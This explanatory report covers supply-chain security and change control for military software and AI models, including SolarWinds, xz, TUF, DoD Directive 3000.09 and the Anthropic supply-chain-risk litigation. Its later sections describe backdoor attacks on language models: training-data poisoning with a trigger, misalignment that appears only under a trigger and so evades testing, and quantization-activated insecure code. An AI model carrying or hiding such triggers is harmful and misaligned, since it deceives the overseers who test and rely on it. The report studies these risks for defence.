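Every step can succeed and the aircraft can still receive the wrong program, if each group has checked a different file. In-toto, a system that Cappos, Torres-Arias and other researchers developed at New York University, connects the steps through signed records. The owner of the software signs a "layout", which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files that should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record of the hashes of the files they received and produced. For the navigation correction, the records might be:

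```
step     signed by             received         produced
review   engineer at base      nav.c    a41e    nav.c    a41e
build    supplier's server     nav.c    a41e    nav.bin  7c1f
test     independent tester    nav.bin  7c1f    nav.bin  7c1f
```

Before installation, the aircraft's computer checks the signatures and confirms that each step received what the previous one produced. If someone replaced nav.c between the review and the build, the build record would contain a different hash and the installation would stop.

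A signed record is only as reliable as the machine that made it. If the SolarWinds build server had hashed the approved source before the SUNSPOT malware replaced a source file, the record would have shown approved source and a harmful program under a valid signature. In-toto can address this by requiring matching records from two separate builders, but only if the build is reproducible.

An attack on xz Utils, a free compression program included in most Linux systems, happened at an earlier step in the path. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful corrections to the project, and over about two years gained the authority to publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a back door. Most of the back door was inside compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions that extracted it during the build were in the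 package that people downloaded, but not in the public source repository, where other programmers were likely to look.

On some versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads a library from xz. The back door used this to let the holder of a secret key run commands on the computer. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached some test and early-release versions of Linux, but not the stable releases that most organisations use.

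| | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|
| Step that failed | Build | Writing and review |
| Source code in storage | Clean | Contained part of the back door |
| Signature on the release | Genuine | Genuine |
| Second build from the same source or package | Would have exposed the change | Would have reproduced the back door |

If someone other than the author had compared the xz download package with the repository, they would have found the extra instructions. In-toto can enforce this check by requiring each packaged file to match a reviewed one. But such packages often contain automatically generated files that are not in the repository, so the difference in xz would not necessarily have aroused suspicion.

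The nuclear manual permits open-source software only if the developer has fully reviewed the source code to the level needed for certification. It also discourages dynamic linking, in which a program loads libraries as it starts. The xz library reached the login program through dynamic linking. A reviewer of xz would still have had to question compressed test files that no person could read.

### Signing updates when a thief may have a key

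Once the correction has passed its tests, someone signs it. Under NIST's control CM-14, a computer installs chosen kinds of software only if they are signed with a certificate the organisation has approved. In the simplest arrangement, every aircraft trusts the same key. Anyone who steals that key can sign any program, and the force then has to replace the key on every aircraft without relying on a signature the thief could forge.

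In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine described a way to limit this damage, which became The Update Framework (TUF). It divides the signing authority between four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Usual location of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | Names, sizes and hashes of approved updates | Offline |
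| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current lists of updates | On the update server |
| Timestamp | Hash of the latest snapshot, with an early expiry date | On the update server |

The aircraft leaves the factory with the first root list. To look for an update, it first obtains any newer root lists. It then checks the timestamp, the snapshot and the list of updates, each against the signed information before it. Finally, it downloads the update and compares the update's hash with the one on the list. Version numbers let the aircraft reject lists older than those it has already received.

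An attacker who breaks into the update server gets the snapshot and timestamp keys. They could then keep presenting today's lists as current and so hide a later correction from the aircraft, but they could not approve their own program because that takes the targets key, which is kept elsewhere.

The force can also require several signatures for the root and targets roles. Suppose the first root list names keys A, B and C and requires any two of them. If a thief steals B, the force can issue a replacement:

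```
root 1:  keys A, B, C    any two must sign
root 2:  keys A, C, D    any two must sign

root 2 carries signatures from A and C
```

An aircraft accepts the second list only if it has enough signatures under both the old rules and the new ones. Signatures from A and C satisfy both, so the aircraft stops accepting signatures from B, and no technician has to visit. An aircraft that has been out of contact for a year can apply each missed root list in order. If the thief gets two of the three keys before anyone notices, they can issue their own root list, and the force would have to reload the correct one by hand.

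Expiry dates are hard to use in the field because an aircraft at a remote base may have no recent timestamp, and it also needs a clock that an enemy cannot set back. The force could choose a longer expiry period, but an enemy could then hide an urgent correction for longer. Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, adds a way to choose software for each vehicle. It uses one list of approved software, signed with keys kept offline, and a second list from a server that selects the versions for a particular car. The car installs only software that appears on both lists. An armed force could use the first list for software its engineers have approved and the second for the versions each aircraft should have before its next mission.

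TUF protects an update after someone has approved it, so it would have delivered the altered Orion program and the xz back door like any other release.

The nuclear manual's delivery rules apply whenever software travels outside the weapon system's immediate control. Encryption, a digital signature or a similar method must protect it. The Department of the Air Force prefers NSA-approved encryption. If a programme omits this protection, any machine that could alter the software in transit may need the same sabotage analysis as the weapon's own software. Rewritable media, such as memory sticks, must use a format that reveals tampering. With write-once discs, the developer records everything in one session and closes the disc to further writing. A different program from the one that wrote the disc then compares it with the original, so that a malicious writing program cannot be used to check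 its own output.

### Loading the program and keeping the record

At the base, the technician loads the signed correction. NIST advises organisations to let only qualified and authorised people begin a change, and suggests set times for changes, which would make an installation at any other hour stand out. After the installation, staff can check that the security functions it affects still work. NIST's control SI-7 requires tools that detect any later unauthorised changes to software. The agency decides how the computer responds when the tools find one, such as by alerting staff, restarting, or stopping some or all of its functions.

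The nuclear manual is far more specific. It allows only certified configurations into operational use, and the verifiers can compare the certified files with the operational ones bit for bit. No part of the program runs until the system has loaded and verified all of it. The system treats the load as failed until it receives a positive result, and it reports the outcome to the crew. The weapon system must also use secure boot or a similar method. Developers fill unused permanent memory with a pattern that the processor handles safely, in case a fault or an attacker diverts the program there.

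If the software detects an unauthorised modification while running, it must stop all critical signals and return to a known safe state, in which the weapon will not detonate even if it receives the final command. Stopping is the right response for a nuclear weapon because the Department of the Air Force generally classes a failure to launch as a reliability problem and a failure to make the weapon safe as a safety problem.

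Stopping the patrol aircraft's flight software in the air, however, could cause a crash, so its designers would need something to take over, such as a simpler program that engineers had already verified. They would also have to consider that an enemy might deliberately trigger the alarm to force the aircraft onto the simpler program.

Records let investigators find out how a harmful change got in. NIST's controls require agencies to keep records of changes. They also include an option to keep earlier versions of the software, so that staff can return to one if an update fails. An old version may contain a fault that an enemy knows about, so the record should show which versions staff may still reinstall.

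For nuclear software, the records have to be "non-repudiable", meaning that people cannot plausibly deny what they did. The records cover the source code, the finished programs, and the verification tools and procedures. Each entry in the verification report gives the procedure, the name of the person who carried it out and the result. If a harmful function were discovered later, investigators could identify who should have found it.

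### Frequent updates beside nuclear software

Many software teams use continuous delivery, in which automated tools build, test and release each small change, sometimes several times a day. Attachment 2 of the nuclear manual forbids this for nuclear-critical software and for anything else that needs NSATE or NSCCA. The Department of the Air Force reasons that continuous delivery relies only on the development programme's own testing, while nuclear weapons require a check by someone outside the programme. It adds that civil aviation and nuclear power regulators also call for independent verification.

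Other software in the same weapon system can still have frequent updates if its designers make sure that it cannot influence the critical part. They have to meet these conditions:

- The two kinds of software run on separate processors, or an operating system keeps their memory apart.
- The critical software accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
- Status information leaves the critical software over a physical link that carries data in one direction only.
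- The critical software sends this information automatically and never in reply to a request.
- Any critical signals that pass through the other software are encrypted, and that software has no means of decrypting them.

The fourth condition is needed because a request is also an input. If the outside program could ask for status, an attacker might send a malformed request to exploit a flaw in the code that reads it. The arrangement resembles Biba's strict integrity policy, in which a high-integrity program never reads low-integrity data, but here the wiring enforces the rule.

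Suppose the outside program logs the weapon's condition for maintenance staff. The developers could release a new version every week. A bad version might record the wrong condition and lead someone to miss a fault, but it would have no way to send anything to the weapon.

The independent verifiers review the design and the release process at the start and do not need to examine every release. Automated regression tests of the connections run on each release. A programme that finds the tests too slow should add equipment rather than drop tests. Any change to the critical software goes back through full certification. The safety branch can also order a new examination of that software once enough changes have accumulated around it.

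This arrangement suits only software that the critical part does not need. If a bomber's nuclear-critical software used the corrected navigation data, the correction could not take the faster route, because the data would have to flow into the critical part.

### Faster approval for other military software

Most military software falls outside the nuclear manual. The usual obstacle to changing it is the authorization to operate, which can take months to obtain and typically lasts up to three years. If an update has to wait for a new authorization, the fault it corrects remains open to attack. An enemy who obtains the corrected version during the wait can compare it with the old one to find the fault.

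In February 2022 the Defense Department set out the conditions for a continuous authorization. The responsible official approves a team and its way of working, and the team can then release updates without a new authorization for each one. To qualify, the team must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend the system, and use an approved process for secure development.

In April 2025 Katie Arrington, who was performing the duties of the department's chief information officer, ordered work on the Software Fast Track, a quicker way to approve software from suppliers. The plan relied on inventories of each product's components and on assessments by outside specialists, with AI tools helping to review the evidence. In September the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which divides security work into five phases from design to operation and relies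 heavily on automation and continuous monitoring. The department said its previous framework had depended too much on static checklists and manual processes.

These reforms are well justified where the old procedure added delay without finding faults. A three-year-old authorization describes a system that may have changed many times since. Continuous monitoring could detect an unauthorized change on the day it happens, and a team that frequently releases small updates can find the cause of a failure more easily than one that releases a large update every year.

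But continuous authorization places more trust in the systems that build and release software. After hackers gained control of part of SolarWinds' system, each release carried their back door to more customers. A team allowed to release updates without separate approval could spread a harmful change through a fleet before anyone examined it. Building each release on two separately managed servers and checking that the results match would reduce this risk without adding much delay.

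A component inventory does not reveal a back door that nobody knows about. An accurate inventory in early 2024 would have listed xz 5.6.0, which contained a back door, as the current version from the project's official maintainer. An inventory drawn up from Orion's source code would not have shown that SUNSPOT replaced a file during the build. Once somebody discovers a back door, the force can use the inventory to find every affected machine quickly.

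In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the independent office that oversees operational testing of major weapons by about half, to 46 people. He said some of its work was redundant. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. The cut was separate from the Software Fast Track, but faster approval leaves fewer chances to find faults before release, which makes independent testing afterwards more important.

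The xz case also shows that delay can protect users. Stable versions of Linux adopt new releases slowly, and Freund found the back door before it reached them. A force might therefore install security corrections quickly and hold back new features for longer. To do that, it needs engineers who can tell the two apart by examining the code, because the author's description may be false. Version 5.6.1 of xz looked like a routine correction, but it still contained the back door and fixed errors that the back door in version 5.6.0 had caused in a testing tool.

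## What counts as a change to a military AI system

An engineer can tell a correction from a new feature in an ordinary program by reading the lines that changed. This does not work for an AI model, because a new version may differ from the old one in billions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning that a person could read. A model can also behave differently while its weights stay the same, for example after someone rewrites its instructions or moves it to another server.

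American rules increasingly depend on how large a change is. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, agencies must ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define that phrase. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a directive of 28 September on counter-drone equipment, which bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the official announcement, this bar applies only to the same system, configuration and use case. An official who receives new weights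 for a drone-recognition model therefore has to decide whether it is still the same system.

### The parts that shape behaviour

Suppose the patrol aircraft's AI maintenance agent runs on a large language model, which produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. If the force runs the agent on its own computers, these parts determine what it does:

| Part | Who can usually alter it | Does a hash or signature reveal the change? | Can a reviewer predict the effect by reading? |
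|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier, or anyone with a copy and the equipment to train it | Yes | No |
| Standing instructions, placed ahead of every request | Supplier, contractor or the force's administrator | Yes, if someone signs the text | Partly: the model may not follow them |
| Connected tools | Administrator, and the owner of each tool | Yes for local software, no for a remote service | What a tool can do, but not when the model will use it |
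| Reference data that the model looks up | Anyone who can add a document | Yes, but the data may change daily | Partly |
| Filters on requests and answers | Supplier or administrator | Yes | Yes for a list of rules, no if the filter is itself a model |
| Numerical settings | Administrator or operator | Yes, if someone signs the settings file | The direction of the effect, seldom its size |
| Serving software, which runs the model | Supplier, contractor or computer centre | Yes | For large changes, but not small differences in arithmetic |

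If the agent runs on the supplier's computers instead, the supplier can alter most of these parts, and the force has no files to hash, so it has to rely on what the supplier discloses. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for buying language models, which implement White House rules on political neutrality. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that buyers may ask about training, safeguards and other controls that affect a model's answers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that the White House rules do not apply to national security systems, although agencies are encouraged to follow them there where practicable.

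Reference data is the easiest part for a junior person to change. Every technician who writes a fault log adds to what the agent reads. A single hash of the whole collection would change every day, so nobody would notice a harmful addition. Signing each entry separately would at least show who wrote it.

Numerical settings can change an agent's conduct a good deal. Before choosing each token, the model gives every candidate a score *z*. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*:

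```
probability of candidate i  =  exp(z_i / T) / sum of exp(z_j / T) over all candidates

"repair" scores 2, "replace" scores 1

T = 0.5    repair 88%    replace 12%
T = 1      repair 73%    replace 27%
T = 2      repair 62%    replace 38%
```

If an administrator raises the agent's temperature from 0.5 to 2, the agent becomes three times as likely to recommend replacing a part, but the hash of its weights stays the same.

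In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic explained that three faults in its serving software had degraded the answers of its Claude models over the previous weeks. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic said its own evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting.

Serving software may give different answers to the same question even when it is working as intended. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same question 1,000 times and received 80 different answers, although they had set the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick the highest-scoring token. The server had grouped the question with varying numbers of other requests, which changed the order of its additions and therefore the rounding. After they rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers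 matched. Without such a fix, a tester who sees a different answer after an update can't tell from that alone whether the update caused it.

Fitting a model onto a small aircraft computer usually means rounding its weights to fewer digits, a step called quantization. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after rounding, in one case by writing insecure code. A force should therefore test the rounded version it will deploy, even if someone has already tested the original.

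### What a signature on the weights proves

Code signing works on weights as it does on any other file. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model usually comes as several files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list:

```
weights, part 1     7c1f
weights, part 2     03ab
settings            e51d
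signature over the list, made with the supplier's key
```

If a thief alters one weight in part 2 or substitutes an older part 2, that file's hash no longer matches. The signature therefore proves which key-holder vouched for the files and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show what the model learned in training. A supplier who unknowingly trained the model on sabotaged text would sign it in good faith.

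A force can seldom check a model by rebuilding it and comparing the results, as it could with ordinary software. It would need the supplier's training data and perhaps months of computing on thousands of processors, and rounding differences would probably produce different weights anyway. Even an exact rebuild would reproduce any sabotage in the training data, so the comparison would not reveal it.

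### How few poisoned documents plant a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much text a saboteur would need to poison a language model. They found that an attack requires a nearly constant number of poisoned samples (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

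The team trained models of four sizes from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models, counting repeated runs and extra runs with different amounts of clean data. They then tested each model on 300 passages of clean text, with and without the trigger.

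A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. They contain about 420,000 tokens in all, so their share of the data falls steeply as the models grow:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

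Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 90 harmful examples were usually enough, whether there were thousands of clean examples or hundreds of thousands.

The researchers tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in these models, all small by commercial standards. They did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or for subtler sabotage, such as writing flawed code on command. An attacker also has to get the documents past the supplier's selection of training data. Further training can remove a trigger, but the most efficient method uses examples of the trigger followed by normal behaviour, which requires knowing the trigger.

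This result means that a force cannot use the size of an update to decide whether to retest. Even 0.001% more training text could be enough to plant a trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss it, because a six-character trigger drawn from 40 possible characters has about four billion forms. Verifiers of nuclear software deal with the same problem by reading the source code, but they can't read a model's weights that way. The force should therefore treat any version trained on new outside text as unexamined, and ask where the text came from and who could add to it.

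A record of training data would show which models used a dataset later found to be poisoned, just as a component inventory shows which systems contain a faulty component. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams using AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A force could keep a similar record for every deployed model.

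### Narrow training with wide effects

Unlike poisoning, which needs an attacker, fine-tuning by a model's owner can also change its conduct in areas the training did not cover. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans, for instance, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about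 6% of the time.

A model fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user asked for it for a security class, showed practically no effect either. The harm seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A reviewer who checked only the code in the two insecure sets would have found it identical.

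In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a force that tested it without the trigger would have approved it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. They also identified a pattern of activity inside the model that indicated misalignment, which testers could eventually check for in addition to the model's answers.

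These experiments used deliberately bad examples, and the secure-code comparison suggests that careful fine-tuning need not have the same result. But Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions could also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, though harmful examples had a larger effect.

An armed force might train a model on bad examples so that the model can write malicious code for exercises or recognise faulty repairs. In ordinary software, engineers can often limit retesting to the changed lines and whatever connects to them, but they can't limit it this way after fine-tuning a model. If the force fine-tunes the maintenance agent on repair records, it should rerun every test that the original passed, including tests of how the agent handles orders, secrets and its own permissions.

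### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a modification

The main American rule on changes to autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons it calls autonomous, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

After a weapon's first operational test, the service that owns it must test any further change to make sure critical safety features still work. The directive's 2012 edition specified a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether an update has broken anything. The 2023 edition instead calls for the "best-available" methods, with automated tools where feasible. Testers must also identify any new "operating state", meaning what the weapon is doing at a given moment.

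The directive calls a table of permitted moves between operating states a state transition matrix. For a hypothetical armed drone, it might look like this.

| From | To search | To track | To ask operator | To attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | yes | no | no |
| Track | yes | – | yes | no |
| Ask operator | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Attack | yes | no | no | – |

Suppose an update lets the drone go straight from tracking to attacking when it loses its radio link. That update changes one "no" in the matrix to a "yes". A change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon, and a new or revised state needs its own tests. Under the 2023 text, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs both kinds of testing. Hegseth cut the Director's staff in 2025.

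The same update turns a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one, so the drone would normally need senior review. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

A weapon that has already passed senior review needs it again if a modification takes it outside the earlier approval because one of these differs substantially:

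- the system's algorithms;
- its intended missions;
- where it will operate;
- its intended targets;
- the countermeasures expected from an enemy.

The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need.

These rules do not handle new weights well. If the supplier replaces the model that recognises targets, the drone can mistake more lorries for tanks even though every entry in its matrix stays the same. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the specific trigger for testing a new operating state does not. Senior review depends on whether the new weights make the "algorithms" substantially different, and the directive gives no way to measure that. A sensible measure would compare the old and new models' errors on the same test cases. Counting changed weights would be useless, because even a minor round of training can alter nearly all of them.

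The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It would therefore probably not cover the maintenance agent unless the force treated the agent as part of a weapon.

In a June memorandum, the White House ordered the department to update the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so some details of the 2023 text may already be out of date. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the department would reduce them if it shortened testing. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) called for updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them.

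### The British approach in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, whether or not a weapon is involved. Teams must assess the ethical risks of each project, and senior officials or ministers make decisions about the most serious risks. Named officers in each part of the organisation are accountable for the responsible use of AI, and the duty to keep a system safe and reliable continues for the system's whole life.

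A British version of the maintenance agent would come under JSP 936 from the start, because the policy applies whether or not a system selects targets. A new model, a new tool and a new source of reference data would all be relevant to the agent's risk assessment. The American directive is more specific about weapons, since it names the kinds of modification that send an approved weapon back for review. The British approach depends more on the project team's judgement, and a team that regarded fine-tuning on repair records as a minor change might not think to test the agent on unrelated tasks, where Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning did damage.

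### Fielding new commercial models within 30 days

In January 2026 Hegseth set a much faster pace for AI at the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. In a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and he made the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying models. A summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), gives the same interval.

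Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and gives a monthly board the power to waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive parts of it, though the memorandum does not settle this.

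The argument for changing models quickly is strong. Newer models are often more capable, and an old one keeps weaknesses that an enemy has had time to study. If testing takes as long as it often does for other military software, the supplier may have replaced the model several times before testing ends. Safety can also require fast changes. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must show that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

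But 30 days is very little time to find rare failures. Suppose a failure happens with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure:

```
(1 - 0.001)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = about 2,994
```

A computer can run 3,000 simulated repairs in an afternoon, but running 3,000 live flights in 30 days would take 100 flights a day. The results also apply only to the conditions the testers chose, so they provide no assurance about a trigger nobody tried. If the supplier releases another model a month later, the testers have to start the count again.

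The force could keep most of the speed by varying the interval according to what the model can do. A model that drafts letters could go into use within days, since a person reads each letter. A new model for the maintenance agent could first run alongside the old one, on the same fault logs but without permission to act, while engineers examined every case where their outputs differed. The force would keep the old version ready to reinstall. The force should fully test a model that helps select targets before using it, even if testing takes longer than 30 days. The January memorandum calls for rapid model updates "across all echelons" without making this distinction.

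Fielding systems quickly also depends on noticing problems afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, though some of the projects were still at an early stage. The division that teaches staff about the Pentagon's guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

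### Training models on classified data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to a defence official it cited, a copy of the model would be trained in a secure data centre, but the department would first evaluate models trained on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Models already answered questions about classified documents, but under the plan information from the documents would become part of the weights.

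Training a model on classified data might make it much better at work that public text hardly covers, such as interpreting radar images, but it also weakens access controls. When a model looks up a Secret report, the computer can check whether the user may read it. Once training has spread the report's contents through the weights, there is no separate file to protect, and the model may repeat them to anyone who asks the right question. The safest rule would give the weights the highest classification of anything in the training data and let only people cleared for all of it use the model, but that would exclude many of the people the department wants to help.

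Existing rules address part of the danger. MeriTalk reports that the software instruction that took effect in September requires contracts for approved AI services to guarantee that government data will not train public models or any other models outside the department. A copy of a model trained and kept inside the department would not break that rule, but it could still reveal one programme's secrets to staff on another.

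Classified training also conflicts with the 30-day target. The trained copy is a different model from the public one, so neither the supplier's tests nor the experience of millions of public users fully applies to it. Each time the supplier releases a new model, the department would have to repeat the classified training and then test the result. If the training took three weeks, nine of the 30 days would remain.

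## Whether the supplier or the armed forces can alter a deployed model

A model's test results no longer apply if someone later changes its weights, instructions or filters. Whether a supplier can make such changes remotely depends on where the model runs and who controls the computers. In 2026, two American courts had to consider whether Anthropic could do this to its model Claude, because the US defence department had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

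### What a remote change requires

Suppose the company that made the patrol aircraft's maintenance agent wants to change the agent without sending anyone to the base. It needs:

- a network link or update channel that reaches the computer running the model;
- control of the copy of the weights on that computer, or an account that can overwrite it;
- a signing key that the computer accepts, if the computer checks signatures;
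- an operator who installs the update, or a setting that installs updates automatically.

The supplier may be able to stop the agent without altering it. If the agent's software needs approval from the supplier's licence server each morning, the supplier can shut the agent down by withholding approval. An expiry date in the software would stop the agent even with no network. The force can check for both by disconnecting a test machine and setting its clock forward a year.

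| | Supplier's public cloud | Government cloud run by a third party | Copy on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's path to the model | Permanent | Only what the cloud company and the force allow | None, since staff carry updates in by hand |
| Who holds the running weights | Supplier | Cloud company | Force |
| Whose key or licence counts | Supplier's | Depends on the contract | Force's, unless the software also needs a licence |
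| Who accepts an update | Supplier | Cloud company and force | Force |
| Can the supplier alter the running model alone? | Yes | No, if the access controls work | No |

In a public cloud, the supplier could replace the model between one question and the next. Some suppliers sell access to a particular version and promise not to change it. If the supplier offered attestation, it could help a customer check that promise.

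In the government cloud, the company that runs the computers can alter the model because it holds the weights and the serving software. An armed force that investigates only the model's maker would overlook this company's access. On an isolated network, the force's own administrators can alter the model, so the force needs to divide authority among them.

The force's own ability to change the model also depends on how the supplier provides it. If the model runs in a public cloud, the force can usually change only the instructions, tools and reference data it supplies, and buy whatever fine-tuning the supplier sells. If the force has the weights on its own network, it could retrain the model, though the licence may forbid this. A supplier can also deliver encrypted weights that can be decrypted only inside an enclave running approved software. The force could then run the model for years without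 being able to correct it.

### The department's claim and Anthropic's reply

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

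In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate such surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

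Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the department's technical case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The next day Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

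Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the first on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April left the second in force while the case continued. The judges did not want to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict, and they noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates. They also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

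Anthropic answered on 22 April in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that after deployment it had no access to the models, could not see how the department used them, and had no technical means to alter or disable them. It said it could influence a model only before deployment, and that the government tested each model before using it. The press summarised this as Anthropic having no "kill switch", a way to disable a product remotely.

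The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that a deployed Claude model is static. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces it. Cloud companies and the department test each new model without Anthropic's supervision. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of requests, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

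This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, who had an interest in the outcome, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. By August it had backed away from the claim of back-door access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it could not trust Anthropic.

### Two rulings under two laws

At the Washington hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it did not matter whether the court considered the current model or its successor, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also quotes Judge Karen Henderson, who saw no evidence of malice and called the department's action "a spectacular overreach". According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk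 Label* (2026), Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the action.

Lin ruled first, on 27 August, finding the California designation unlawful on several grounds, including retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found the department's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

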